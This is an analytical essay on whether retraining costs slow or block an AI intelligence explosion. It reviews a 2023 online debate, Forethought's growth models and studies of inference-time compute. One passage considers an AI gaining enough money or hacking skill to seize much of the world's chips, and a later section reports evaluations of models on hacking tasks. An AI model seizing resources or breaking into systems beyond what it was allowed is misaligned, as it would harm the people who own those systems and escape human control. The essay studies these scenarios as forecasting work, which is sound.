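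The low row shows that retraining doesn't by itself rule out a very fast take-off. Cannell thinks one is unlikely because four things would all have to be true. First, the AI would need enough money or hacking skill to take over much of the world's supply of chips. He estimated that only about a tenth was available to rent, and that renting all of it would cost over $20 million a day. Second, the AI would need a huge design advantage over everyone else. Third, it would have to train across chips around the world almost as well as in a single data centre, or each run would take 10 to 100 times as long. Fourth, the cost of training human-level AI would have to be near the low end of his range.

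He acknowledged that his count of chips would become outdated. With ten times as many chips, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. He also expected that a world with more chips would already have more capable AI, making it harder for any one system to pull far ahead.

The table leaves out software progress, which Cannell treats separately. He thinks evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and arrived at the same general method, so a radically better one is probably very hard to find. He compares this to video games, where programmers got nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware within a few years. A commenter objected that software companies mostly try to save programmers' time rather than computing power, so a lot of waste may remain. Cannell himself says he found room for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (OOM means orders of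 magnitude), though he thought AI would need much of it just to reach a high level. If each level takes a factor of ten, as he assumes, any three orders of magnitude left over would add three levels on the same hardware.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that software can improve very quickly, since it overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it trained on 5,000 specialised chips and on far more games than any person could play in a lifetime, and that a small network can model something as simple as Go. His reply explains AlphaZero's short training run better than it explains AI's success at other tasks. As one reader noted, AI has also beaten the best humans at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game.

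### The code that makes the weights

The most direct reply to DragonGod was that the case for self-improvement never depended on editing weights. The commenter thought an AI could probably improve its weights too, but compared them to compiled code, the machine instructions that programmers rarely edit by hand. In this comparison, a neural network's source code is the ordinary software that defines its design, collects its data, trains it and puts it to use. An AI that can program can improve that software.

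DragonGod answered that no improvement to this code would change how slowly ability grows with computation. That may be true of the shape of the curve relating the two, but a method that needs a tenth of the computation has the same effect as ten times the hardware. Another commenter observed that over a short period, many such one-off gains can look as good as a better curve. People also learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that large gains remain. Beren, one of the reviewers, added that very little was known about how the returns from automated design or data selection scale, and that better models might improve the curve itself for their successors.

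Beren nonetheless agreed with DragonGod that almost every proposed method of self-improvement requires training experiments, so computation for training would be the main constraint. A new design or training method has no effect until someone trains a network with it. Only changes to the programs that use the network, such as better prompts or search procedures, take effect immediately. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that makes changes close to this second kind. It rewrites its own code, which is the program around a language model, and keeps the changes that do well in tests. The model's weights stay the same.

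Retraining costs constrain improvement more when the experiments are larger. One participant in the 2023 discussion assumed that testing a new design meant training a model larger than Meta's 65-billion-weight Llama, at more than $2 million a run, and that the search would need several thousand runs, which comes to many billions of dollars. But researchers usually try ideas on small models first. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated loop built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent changes a training program, trains a tiny model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. The loop kept 20 of about 700 changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, by 11 per cent, and they also worked on a model twice as deep.

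An 11 per cent gain on a tiny model is far from an intelligence explosion, and improvements that work at small scale can fail at large scale. But the example undermines the idea that each improvement needs its own full-sized run. Developers can find many improvements cheaply and combine them in the next big run. They can also use the gains to shorten that run, as Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out.

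A reader of Cannell's post, Mishka, went further and expected large runs to become rare, with AI researchers mostly fine-tuning and combining existing models and getting quick results. Cannell disagreed because he thought large training runs were the only way for language models to acquire much lasting knowledge, though he allowed that shorter and more continuous training might replace them. By then the two sides were fairly close. Mishka thought a relatively slow take-off was likely, and another participant expected software to improve about a hundredfold in 6 to 12 months. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours but far faster than DragonGod's years or decades.

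### Small gains over many steps

Another reviewer, janus, objected to using scaling laws as evidence about ability, because the laws describe the average error over all text, most of which is easy or trivial. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right token in those cases from 0.7 per cent to 37 per cent. Its error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, but its average error over all the text falls by only 0.004. A fall that small could come from a transformation in reasoning or from memorising a few more obscure facts.

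Janus also argued that success over many steps grows much faster than accuracy on one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, later worked this out. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

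A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step can manage about 69 steps with a 50 per cent chance of completing the whole task. At 99.5 per cent accuracy it can manage 138, and at 99.9 per cent almost 700. A short test would show a gain of less than one percentage point between the first model and the last, even though the last can finish tasks ten times as long.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from flattening test scores that progress is ending, but it is weaker against the argument about computation. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length of a task requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly as Kaplan's prediction error, that would again take a million times as much computation. The computation required therefore depends on how fast errors per step actually fall as models grow, which the formula does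 not give.

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models of different sizes could carry out a simple task correctly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Larger models still stayed accurate for many more turns, with no clear sign of diminishing gains. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes of model in each family. Combining the outputs of parallel attempts did not reproduce the benefit of a larger model, which supports the sceptics' view that some gains require a new network.

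The experiment also showed that the formula's assumptions are too optimistic. The best model in this test, with 32 billion weights, started out nearly perfect but fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95 per cent per turn. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Errors on long tasks can therefore lead to more errors, and retraining at a larger size did not fix this, since larger models were no less prone to it.

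### Returns in ability and returns in resources

Beren raised a different objection, arguing that the important return for take-off may be the resources gained from greater ability. In some markets, a firm that is slightly faster or better than its rivals takes nearly all the profit, so a small gain in ability could pay for a great deal of computing power.

A simple model shows what this would require. Suppose that ability is proportional to R^a, where R is the AI's stock of resources, and that the rate at which it gains more is proportional to its ability raised to the power b. Then

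dR/dt = k × R^(ab)

If ab is less than 1, the percentage growth rate of resources falls as they accumulate; if it equals 1, growth is exponential; and if it is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential. Diminishing returns mean only that a is less than 1, so ab can still exceed 1. With a = 0.5, resources would grow faster than exponentially if b were above 2. With a = 0.1, where doubling ability takes about a thousand times the resources, b would have to be above 10.

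DragonGod conceded in a footnote that ability can rise at an accelerating rate over time if resources grow quickly enough, but it is doubtful that they can. A firm that already has the whole market can't gain more of it, so a very high b is unlikely to last. The firm also has to spend its money on chips, and Cannell notes that new ones take months or years to arrive. Beren's objection makes rapid growth more plausible over several years than over a few days.

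### The assumption of a fixed cost per answer

The machines that training leaves free could form a large hardware overhang. DragonGod was unsure from the start how much this overhang would matter, because it would depend on how easily trained models can use more computation at inference and how much they improve when they do. DragonGod admitted to not having "a solid grasp" of this and asked readers with more technical knowledge to address it.

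Beren replied that it was possible in principle and that the brain does something similar, but that AI systems at the time mostly didn't, because inference was "just a forward pass with a fixed cost". Beren thought gains were more likely to come from fine-tuning, which is in effect a very short additional training run.

This was right for a single token, and it is still broadly right for transformers. The mistake was to treat the compute for one pass as the compute for one answer, when a model that reasons in writing makes many passes. The idea of using more compute per answer was already available in 2023, since janus mentioned written chains of thought in the same footnotes and a commenter suggested combining a language model with a search program like AlphaZero's. DragonGod doubted that search would work in settings as complicated as the real world.

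Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length in writing before answering, have since overturned the premise. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, could not complete even four steps in a single turn without written reasoning. R1, the version trained to think first, completed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Thinking first also kept the models' earlier mistakes from disrupting their later work, which making models larger had not done.

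DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation at inference. Beren's guess about short additional training runs was good. But that training produced a model whose owner can get better answers from the same weights by using more computation on each answer. The claim that hardware does nothing for a fixed network is therefore false for such models. The sceptical case now has to rest on the weaker premise that longer thinking stops helping before it can replace a new training run.

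## The case that retraining slows take-off but does not stop it

Even if every real gain in ability needs a new training run, progress could still speed up, because researchers can use better methods to shorten the runs as well as to improve the models. In a rough research note for Forethought in March 2025, Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that retraining would not stop AI progress from accelerating once AI did all the research on its successors. He thought retraining would make the acceleration more gradual, and would probably rule out the fastest scenarios unless training runs had already become much shorter.

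The note is about a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of hardware stays fixed. Its analysis starts when AI can do all the work of AI research, and it doesn't predict when that will happen.

### How software progress can feed on itself

The feedback loop works because better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, which counteracts the loop.

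Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, uses a small example to illustrate the contest between a growing AI workforce and the rising difficulty of research. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress speeds up only if this multiple is below two, because the AI workforce doubles each time.

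To put this more generally, let S be the level of software and R the total amount of research done so far, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let r be the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Then

S = R^r

On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to S, so research accumulates at the rate

dR/dt = c × S = c × R^r

where c is a constant. Software grows r times as fast as research in percentage terms, which gives

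growth rate of S = r × c × R^(r − 1) = r × c × S^((r − 1)/r)

The growth rate doubles each time S doubles N times, where N = r/(r − 1). If r is 1.25, N is 5, which is Davidson's rough median estimate. Each doubling of software then takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so if the first doubling takes one month, the sixth takes half a month. If r is 3, N is 1.5 and each doubling takes only 63 per cent as long as the last. If r is 1, software grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

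Progress that eventually fizzles could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes software about 30 times better in a little under a year. So anyone who expects a slow take-off because r is below 1 must also assume that progress isn't very fast when AI takes over the research.

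When r is above 1, the equations reach infinity in finite time, at time 1/(c × (r − 1)). With r at 1.25 and a first doubling of one month, this happens after 7.7 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that probably no one in the field expects this to happen in reality. But an exponential curve often describes a population's early growth well, even though the population later runs out of room. Similarly, a curve that reaches infinity in finite time could describe AI progress over many orders of magnitude before some limit slows it.

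Whether growth reaches infinity also depends on the measure. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes growth to infinity from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, hardware or other outside inputs. Davidson's argument depends only on self-sustaining acceleration, and he uses the time to infinity as a convenient endpoint.

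### One extra doubling

In the model so far, a better algorithm improves the AI workforce as soon as someone finds it. Davidson adds a second step, in which developers train a new AI system before they benefit. To double the overall pace, they now have to do both the research and the training twice as fast.

If N is 5, five doublings of software double the pace of research. Developers can use one more doubling to halve the training time. They would normally use a twofold gain in training efficiency to make a better model with the same computation, but they could instead make an equally good model with half the computation, which takes half the time on the same chips. So the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

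Suppose the first training run takes 100 days. After six doublings, training is 64 times as efficient. A 50-day run on the same chips performs half as many operations, so the new model has 32 times the effective compute of the first. That is the five doublings needed to make research twice as fast. After another six doublings, the run takes 25 days.

Davidson summarises this as acceleration taking about 20 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes one month in both cases, the total time to infinity rises by nearly the same proportion, from 7.7 to 9.2 months. In a very aggressive scenario, where the pace would double with every doubling of software, retraining raises N from 1 to 2 and the total time from 2 to 3.4 months. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the most extreme forecasts. An N of 1 is extreme because r/(r − 1) falls to 1 only if r is infinite.

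The rule also implies that cutting a 100-day training run to one day would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, a trillionfold gain, because each halving of the run's length takes six doublings. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much.

### The spreadsheet results

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without, and in these the delay is much larger. The table gives the number of months to infinity, with the values of r calculated from N.

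| r | N | Without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson's main example is the row with N at 3, where the explosion lengthens from 5 months to 16. Across all four rows, a 100-day first run makes the explosion last 3 to 3.5 times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. He concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely if the first run takes 100 days, but much more plausible if runs have already shrunk to a month or less.

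The spreadsheet with retraining starts with a model that took 10^29 FLOP and 100 days to train. Half of the chips then do research and the other half keep training the model, using better algorithms as they become available. If E is the model's total effective training computation compared with the start, and time is in days, two equations describe the process:

dR/dt = E / 60

dE/dt = R^r / 200

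The 60 is the number of days the first model, using half the chips, would take to double the total amount of research. The 200 is the number of days half the chips would need to repeat the original 100-day run. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to E.

Early progress is slow because a few weeks of extra training add little to the 100 days already spent. A table in Davidson's note lists E as 1.6 after 60 days, 2.5 after 100 and 13 after 200. The text beside it gives different figures, a gain of more than threefold after 100 days and a hundredfold after 200. The two equations reproduce the table when r is 1.5, the value in the main example, while the figures in the text fit an r of 2. The table's figures are therefore the right ones to use with the 16-month result.

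The time to infinity does not show how soon large gains arrive. By the same equations, with r at 1.5, E rises a thousandfold in about 350 days with retraining and in less than four months without it. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, the same rise would take three years. Progress can therefore be very rapid even when retraining delays it threefold.

However, Davidson's median for N is 5, and even the slowest row of the table uses 4.3. With r set to 1.25, the equations give roughly two and a half years to infinity and about 16 months for the first thousandfold gain. His best guess about acceleration, combined with a 100-day first run, therefore produces a slower explosion than his headline example.

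### Why the two methods disagree

In the first calculation, developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. The spreadsheets start with research about ten times as fast as in 2025, but the first run still takes 100 days. That could happen if AI research were suddenly automated and nobody had prepared for it. If automation came gradually, developers would probably have shortened their runs along the way.

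If training time halves whenever the pace doubles, a tenfold faster pace would already have cut a 100-day run to 10 days. With a 10-day run and r again at 1.5, the equations give a total of about 160 days, compared with 120 without retraining. The simple rule gives the same one-third increase when N rises from 3 to 4. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long a training run takes on the day AI research becomes fully automatic.

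### Testing the assumptions

The delay in the spreadsheets depends partly on how they divide the chips. Davidson writes that all the chips do research in the version without retraining, but only half do in the version with it. Yet he gives both versions the same starting speed, at which software would double in 35 days if AI labour stayed constant. That speed fits a calculation with half the chips. The threefold delay therefore includes only the wait for training, not the slowdown from taking chips away from research. If twice as many chips did twice as much research, the version without retraining would finish in half the time, and the delay would be closer to sixfold.

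The spreadsheet also models retraining as adding more training to the existing model, which keeps everything it has already learned, rather than as training a new model from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, who doubts that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress, made a version in which each model starts from scratch, but the note doesn't include its results.

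A rough calculation suggests that the difference need not be large at first. Suppose all the chips do research for 108 days and then all of them train a new model for 92 days. With r at 1.5 and the first model doing all the research, total research grows 4.6 times and algorithms become 9.9 times as efficient. On day 200 the new model has about 9 times the effective compute of the first, compared with 13 times in the spreadsheet. However, the project would have no new model until then, and the calculation doesn't cover later generations.

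Davidson's simple rule treats research and training as consecutive steps, although he notes that they overlap in practice. By his 2025 figures, training took about three months and leading developers released a major new model every one to two years. If the steps are strictly serial and training still takes three months, even infinitely fast research can only make the cycle four to eight times as fast. Amdahl's law sets the same limit on a team of workers. Overlap makes better use of the waiting time, but as long as each run needs all the training chips, a new model can't appear more than once every three months. Each model would also miss the discoveries researchers make during its training run. The forecast of continued acceleration therefore depends on shorter runs.

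Using half as much computation halves the length of a training run only if the chips stay equally busy. If a model can learn from half as many weight updates, the run gets shorter directly, because the updates happen one after another. Halving the work in each update may save less time, because the same number of chips then split less work and spend more of their time exchanging results. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread the work across chips well enough.

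Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. A developer might train for months to get a slightly better model when progress is slow, but when progress is very fast, that model would be out of date before it was finished. For example, if training became thirty times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that long runs might turn out to be unavoidable.

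The effect of the remaining delay depends largely on whether it shrinks along with everything else. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that an obstacle which makes every step 50 per cent longer doesn't stop acceleration. Steps of 100, 50 and 25 days would become 150, 75 and 37.5 days, each still half as long as the last. But an obstacle that adds 30 days to every step would turn them into 130, 80 and 55 days, and no later step could take less than 30 days. Retraining resembles the first obstacle if developers can keep shortening their training runs, and the second if they can't.

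*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this point mathematically, using the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which it calls the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so growth can't become infinite in that period, however much each generation improves AI. Even if generation times shrink towards zero, they must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the nth generation takes 1/n months, for example, the total time still grows without limit. The paper considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation improved AI by the same proportion, the paper would expect growth to accelerate for a period and then become exponential, but very fast.

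This result corrects the mathematics of an explosion but does not make one much less alarming. Suppose each generation doubles the level of software and takes at least ten days, including training. Thirty-six generations could then fit into a year, raising the level of software about 70 billion times, though it would almost certainly reach some other limit first. If each generation took at least three months instead, software could improve only sixteenfold in a year. So the length of the shortest useful training run matters far more than whether the run can shrink to nothing.

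On the other hand, Davidson's note leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better prompts and tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and fine-tuning. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet without retraining describes these better, and that large enough gains from them could allow a very fast take-off. If progress came from both kinds of improvement, the main example would last between 5 and 16 months.

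### How big and how fast

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden published a fuller set of estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent. For the same amounts of progress within four months, they put the chances at roughly 40 and 10 per cent.

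Each "year" here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. Since computing power stays fixed in their model, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress.

Their starting point is an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They then drew values at random for four quantities and ran the model many times:

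| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible further gain, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles. At 0.3, twice as many researchers work only 1.23 times as fast, because they get in each other's way and have to share the chips for experiments. The simple model above assumes that twice the researchers do twice the research, which makes p equal to 1. In the fuller model,

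N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

so the middle values, 0.3 and 1.2, give an N of 20. Davidson and Houlden's own rough figure of 5 comes from an r of 2.5, which they choose to represent cases where progress accelerates. Their model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits, so acceleration eventually turns into deceleration and nothing goes to infinity.

The estimate of r has the most influence on whether progress accelerates at all, and it rests on a long series of judgements. The estimate starts at 1.4, from an Epoch AI study of how quickly the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems fell as the number of researchers grew. Davidson and Houlden double this because better training also produces more capable models, and raise it to about 4 to allow for improvements after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing,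 to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over the research.

Small changes to these judgements can move r across the critical value of 1. For instance, the doubling for more capable models is a compromise between toy experiments in machine learning, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With everything else unchanged, the final r would be about 1.0 using the lower factor and about 1.5 using the higher one. Davidson and Houlden reflect this uncertainty in their wide range for r, which gives a 58 per cent chance that it is above 1. They also say that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A reader of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* still thought that it should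 have put more emphasis on how crude its estimates were.

An appendix estimates r at 1 to 2 for gains that make AI cheaper to run but not more capable, which is high enough for acceleration to be fairly likely. Some of these gains, such as storing the weights with less precision, need no new training run. But this range doesn't include the reductions that brought the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Reducing it in the same proportion gives 0.3 to 0.6, which would be too low for progress to keep accelerating. An explosion would then also require more capable models, so the time needed to train them would matter.

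The main estimate of 60 per cent only partly accounts for retraining. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for it when choosing the initial speed-up, but the main model doesn't require training runs to become shorter as progress accelerates. A separate version adds this requirement by raising N to N + 1, as in the March note. This hardly changes the results. With the extra doubling, the chance of three years' progress in one year is 57 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without it, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year is 19 per cent, compared with 17 per cent.

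Retraining has so little effect partly because acceleration is gradual in the typical case. Raising N from 20 to 21 makes almost no difference. When progress is slowing, the same rule helps slightly, because developers can lengthen training runs again and make better models. The small differences between the percentages may also be due to chance, since another set of runs of the main version produced 57 and 18 per cent.

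This version doesn't test the March note's more worrying case, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so their middle speed-up of eight times means a doubling every 11 days, or about nine doublings during one 100-day run. If those doublings depended on new models, research couldn't proceed at that speed. The finding that retraining barely matters therefore assumes that runs have already become short, or that most of the initial speed-up doesn't depend on new training runs.

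All of these models also measure AI software by a single number. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by this measure, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computation on those tasks. A single number can't show which kind of progress is running out. This matters for retraining because an owner can often get more output from an existing model immediately, but a model that can do new kinds of research may need a long training run.

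Shorter runs could also make some discoveries less useful. On fixed hardware, a run that takes half as long uses half as many operations, and some algorithms bring large gains only in very large runs. Forethought concedes that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training computation, r would also halve, and that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Halving the middle estimate of r, 1.2, would give 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's reduction for fixed hardware already covers some of this effect, so halving r again may count part of it twice. But r is so close to 1 that even a much smaller reduction would make progress slow down instead of accelerating.

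## How much longer thinking can replace training

If longer thinking stops helping well before it can replace a training run, the sceptics are still right that large gains in capability require retraining. Researchers can test this by keeping a model's weights fixed, increasing the computation it uses on each task, and comparing it with a model that had more training. The result depends on how much extra inference makes up for a tenfold cut in training, and on how large a cut extra inference can make up for.

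### How a fixed model uses more computation

A model that has to answer 47 × 36 immediately must get the start of 1,692 from a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its working, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two. The model reads each line when it writes the next. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of working runs through 80,000 layers in sequence before it answers, instead of 80.

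A longer chain of thought also gives the model room to revise its answer. For example, it can put its answer back into the original equation and try another method if the two sides differ. This only helps if the model can recognise a wrong answer.

A search program has the model propose several possible next steps, scores each partial solution, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating a longer chain of reasoning, a set of separate attempts and a search as one "budget", because they need different amounts of computation and fail in different ways.

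All these methods bring diminishing returns. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation used, so if a tenfold increase adds five points, the next five points take a hundred times the original computation. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for computation, this trend is a straight line, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* says that over a wide enough range it becomes an S-curve, flat at both ends. Such a chart can't show how well a model reasons, because brute-force repetition produces much the same line.

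### Early exchange rates

One early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. To choose a move, a search program builds a tree of possible continuations and calls the network for each position it adds. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the program uses those estimates to select which continuations to explore next. The computation per move therefore depends on the size of the tree, which can be changed after training. Jones used 64 positions per move in training, then tested some of the 9 × 9 networks with 1 to 512.

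Each network's strength followed an S-curve as its search tree grew. Across networks, ten times as much training gave the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the tree shrank to a single position. Jones had expected that search would need much less compute to replace training. His later explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet.

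Replacing ten times as much training with fifteen times as much thinking can save computation, because training takes far more computation than a single answer. Suppose this exchange rate applied to the 100-billion-weight example model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Ten times as much training would take an extra 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP once, while fifteen times as much thinking would take an extra 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP per answer. Longer thinking would therefore use less computation in total for the first 1.9 billion answers, and for more than that if the better-trained model were also larger and so used more computation per answer. A company serving the public would exceed that number, but a laboratory with a few thousand hard research problems would stay far below it.

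Villalobos and Atkinson looked for similar rates in other AI systems in 2023, in Epoch AI's study *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They expected the following for models such as GPT-4:

| Type of task | Extra inference per task | Training saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Reasoning in sequence, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
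| Tasks where a computer can check answers cheaply | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The bottom row, which covers writing programs and proving formal theorems, is the least certain. In these tasks, a model can keep trying until an attempt passes. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve over twice the range of their data to get this estimate, and in an easier set of mathematics problems, more attempts eventually stopped helping. When a programming system could submit only ten answers, about 28 times as much inference allowed a tenfold reduction in training, and adding more inference allowed no further reduction.

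They also repeated Jones's work and found that a larger network could not always replace search. Once a player was within 500 rating points of perfect play, only more search helped. At a gap of 500 points, the weaker player wins about one game in nineteen.

These rates compare a small model with a larger one that takes more compute to run, so they understate how much extra inference someone who already has the small model would need. In one programming example, cutting training compute tenfold required about 30 times as much inference compute as the larger model used. That was about 1,000 times as much as the small model had originally used.

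Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate how much training written chains of thought could replace. They found little data on how the gains grew with length, and users at the time mostly turned the technique on or off without adjusting the length. With reasoning models, a developer can now let the same model think for a thousand tokens or for millions.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In June 2026 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a much broader test on current kinds of model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave large token budgets to three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model worked inside the same simple agent program, on five sets of tasks:

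- TerminalBench, jobs done through a computer's command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects;
- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, specialist questions from many fields, with the multiple-choice ones left out;
- HealthBench, hard medical conversations that a model scores against doctors' criteria.

A model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the task set. Whenever the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary so that it could continue past the amount of text it could read at once. It could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a standard prompt to refine the answer or try something substantially different. A separate judging model ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

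Each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the program confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer. With feedback, the program reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared scores at the full budget with scores at the highest budget that other evaluators usually allow. The table shows scores averaged across the six models and both conditions.

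| Task set | Number of tasks | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

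The error ranges on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain, because each of the twelve problems is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Some of FrontierMath's public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

The small gains are not directly comparable because the token budgets rose by very different amounts. On TerminalBench, scores rose 1.3 points with a budget increase of only 37 per cent. That is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below the 11.7 on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. The same calculation gives about 6 points for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench, where the budget grew 625-fold. Every model had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual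 16,000 tokens, possibly because the answers depend on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks.

The results on the hacking tasks look more like those on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data on 71 short puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system and find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached its limit early in the attack, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed nearly all of it.

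### Feedback and running out of ideas

Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first raised the success rate there by 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on the other three sets.

Even the results without feedback overstate the models' performance, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whether or not the model settled on that one. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most task sets, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models kept a correct answer once they had found it. In a small trial, having another model choose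 among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some task sets.

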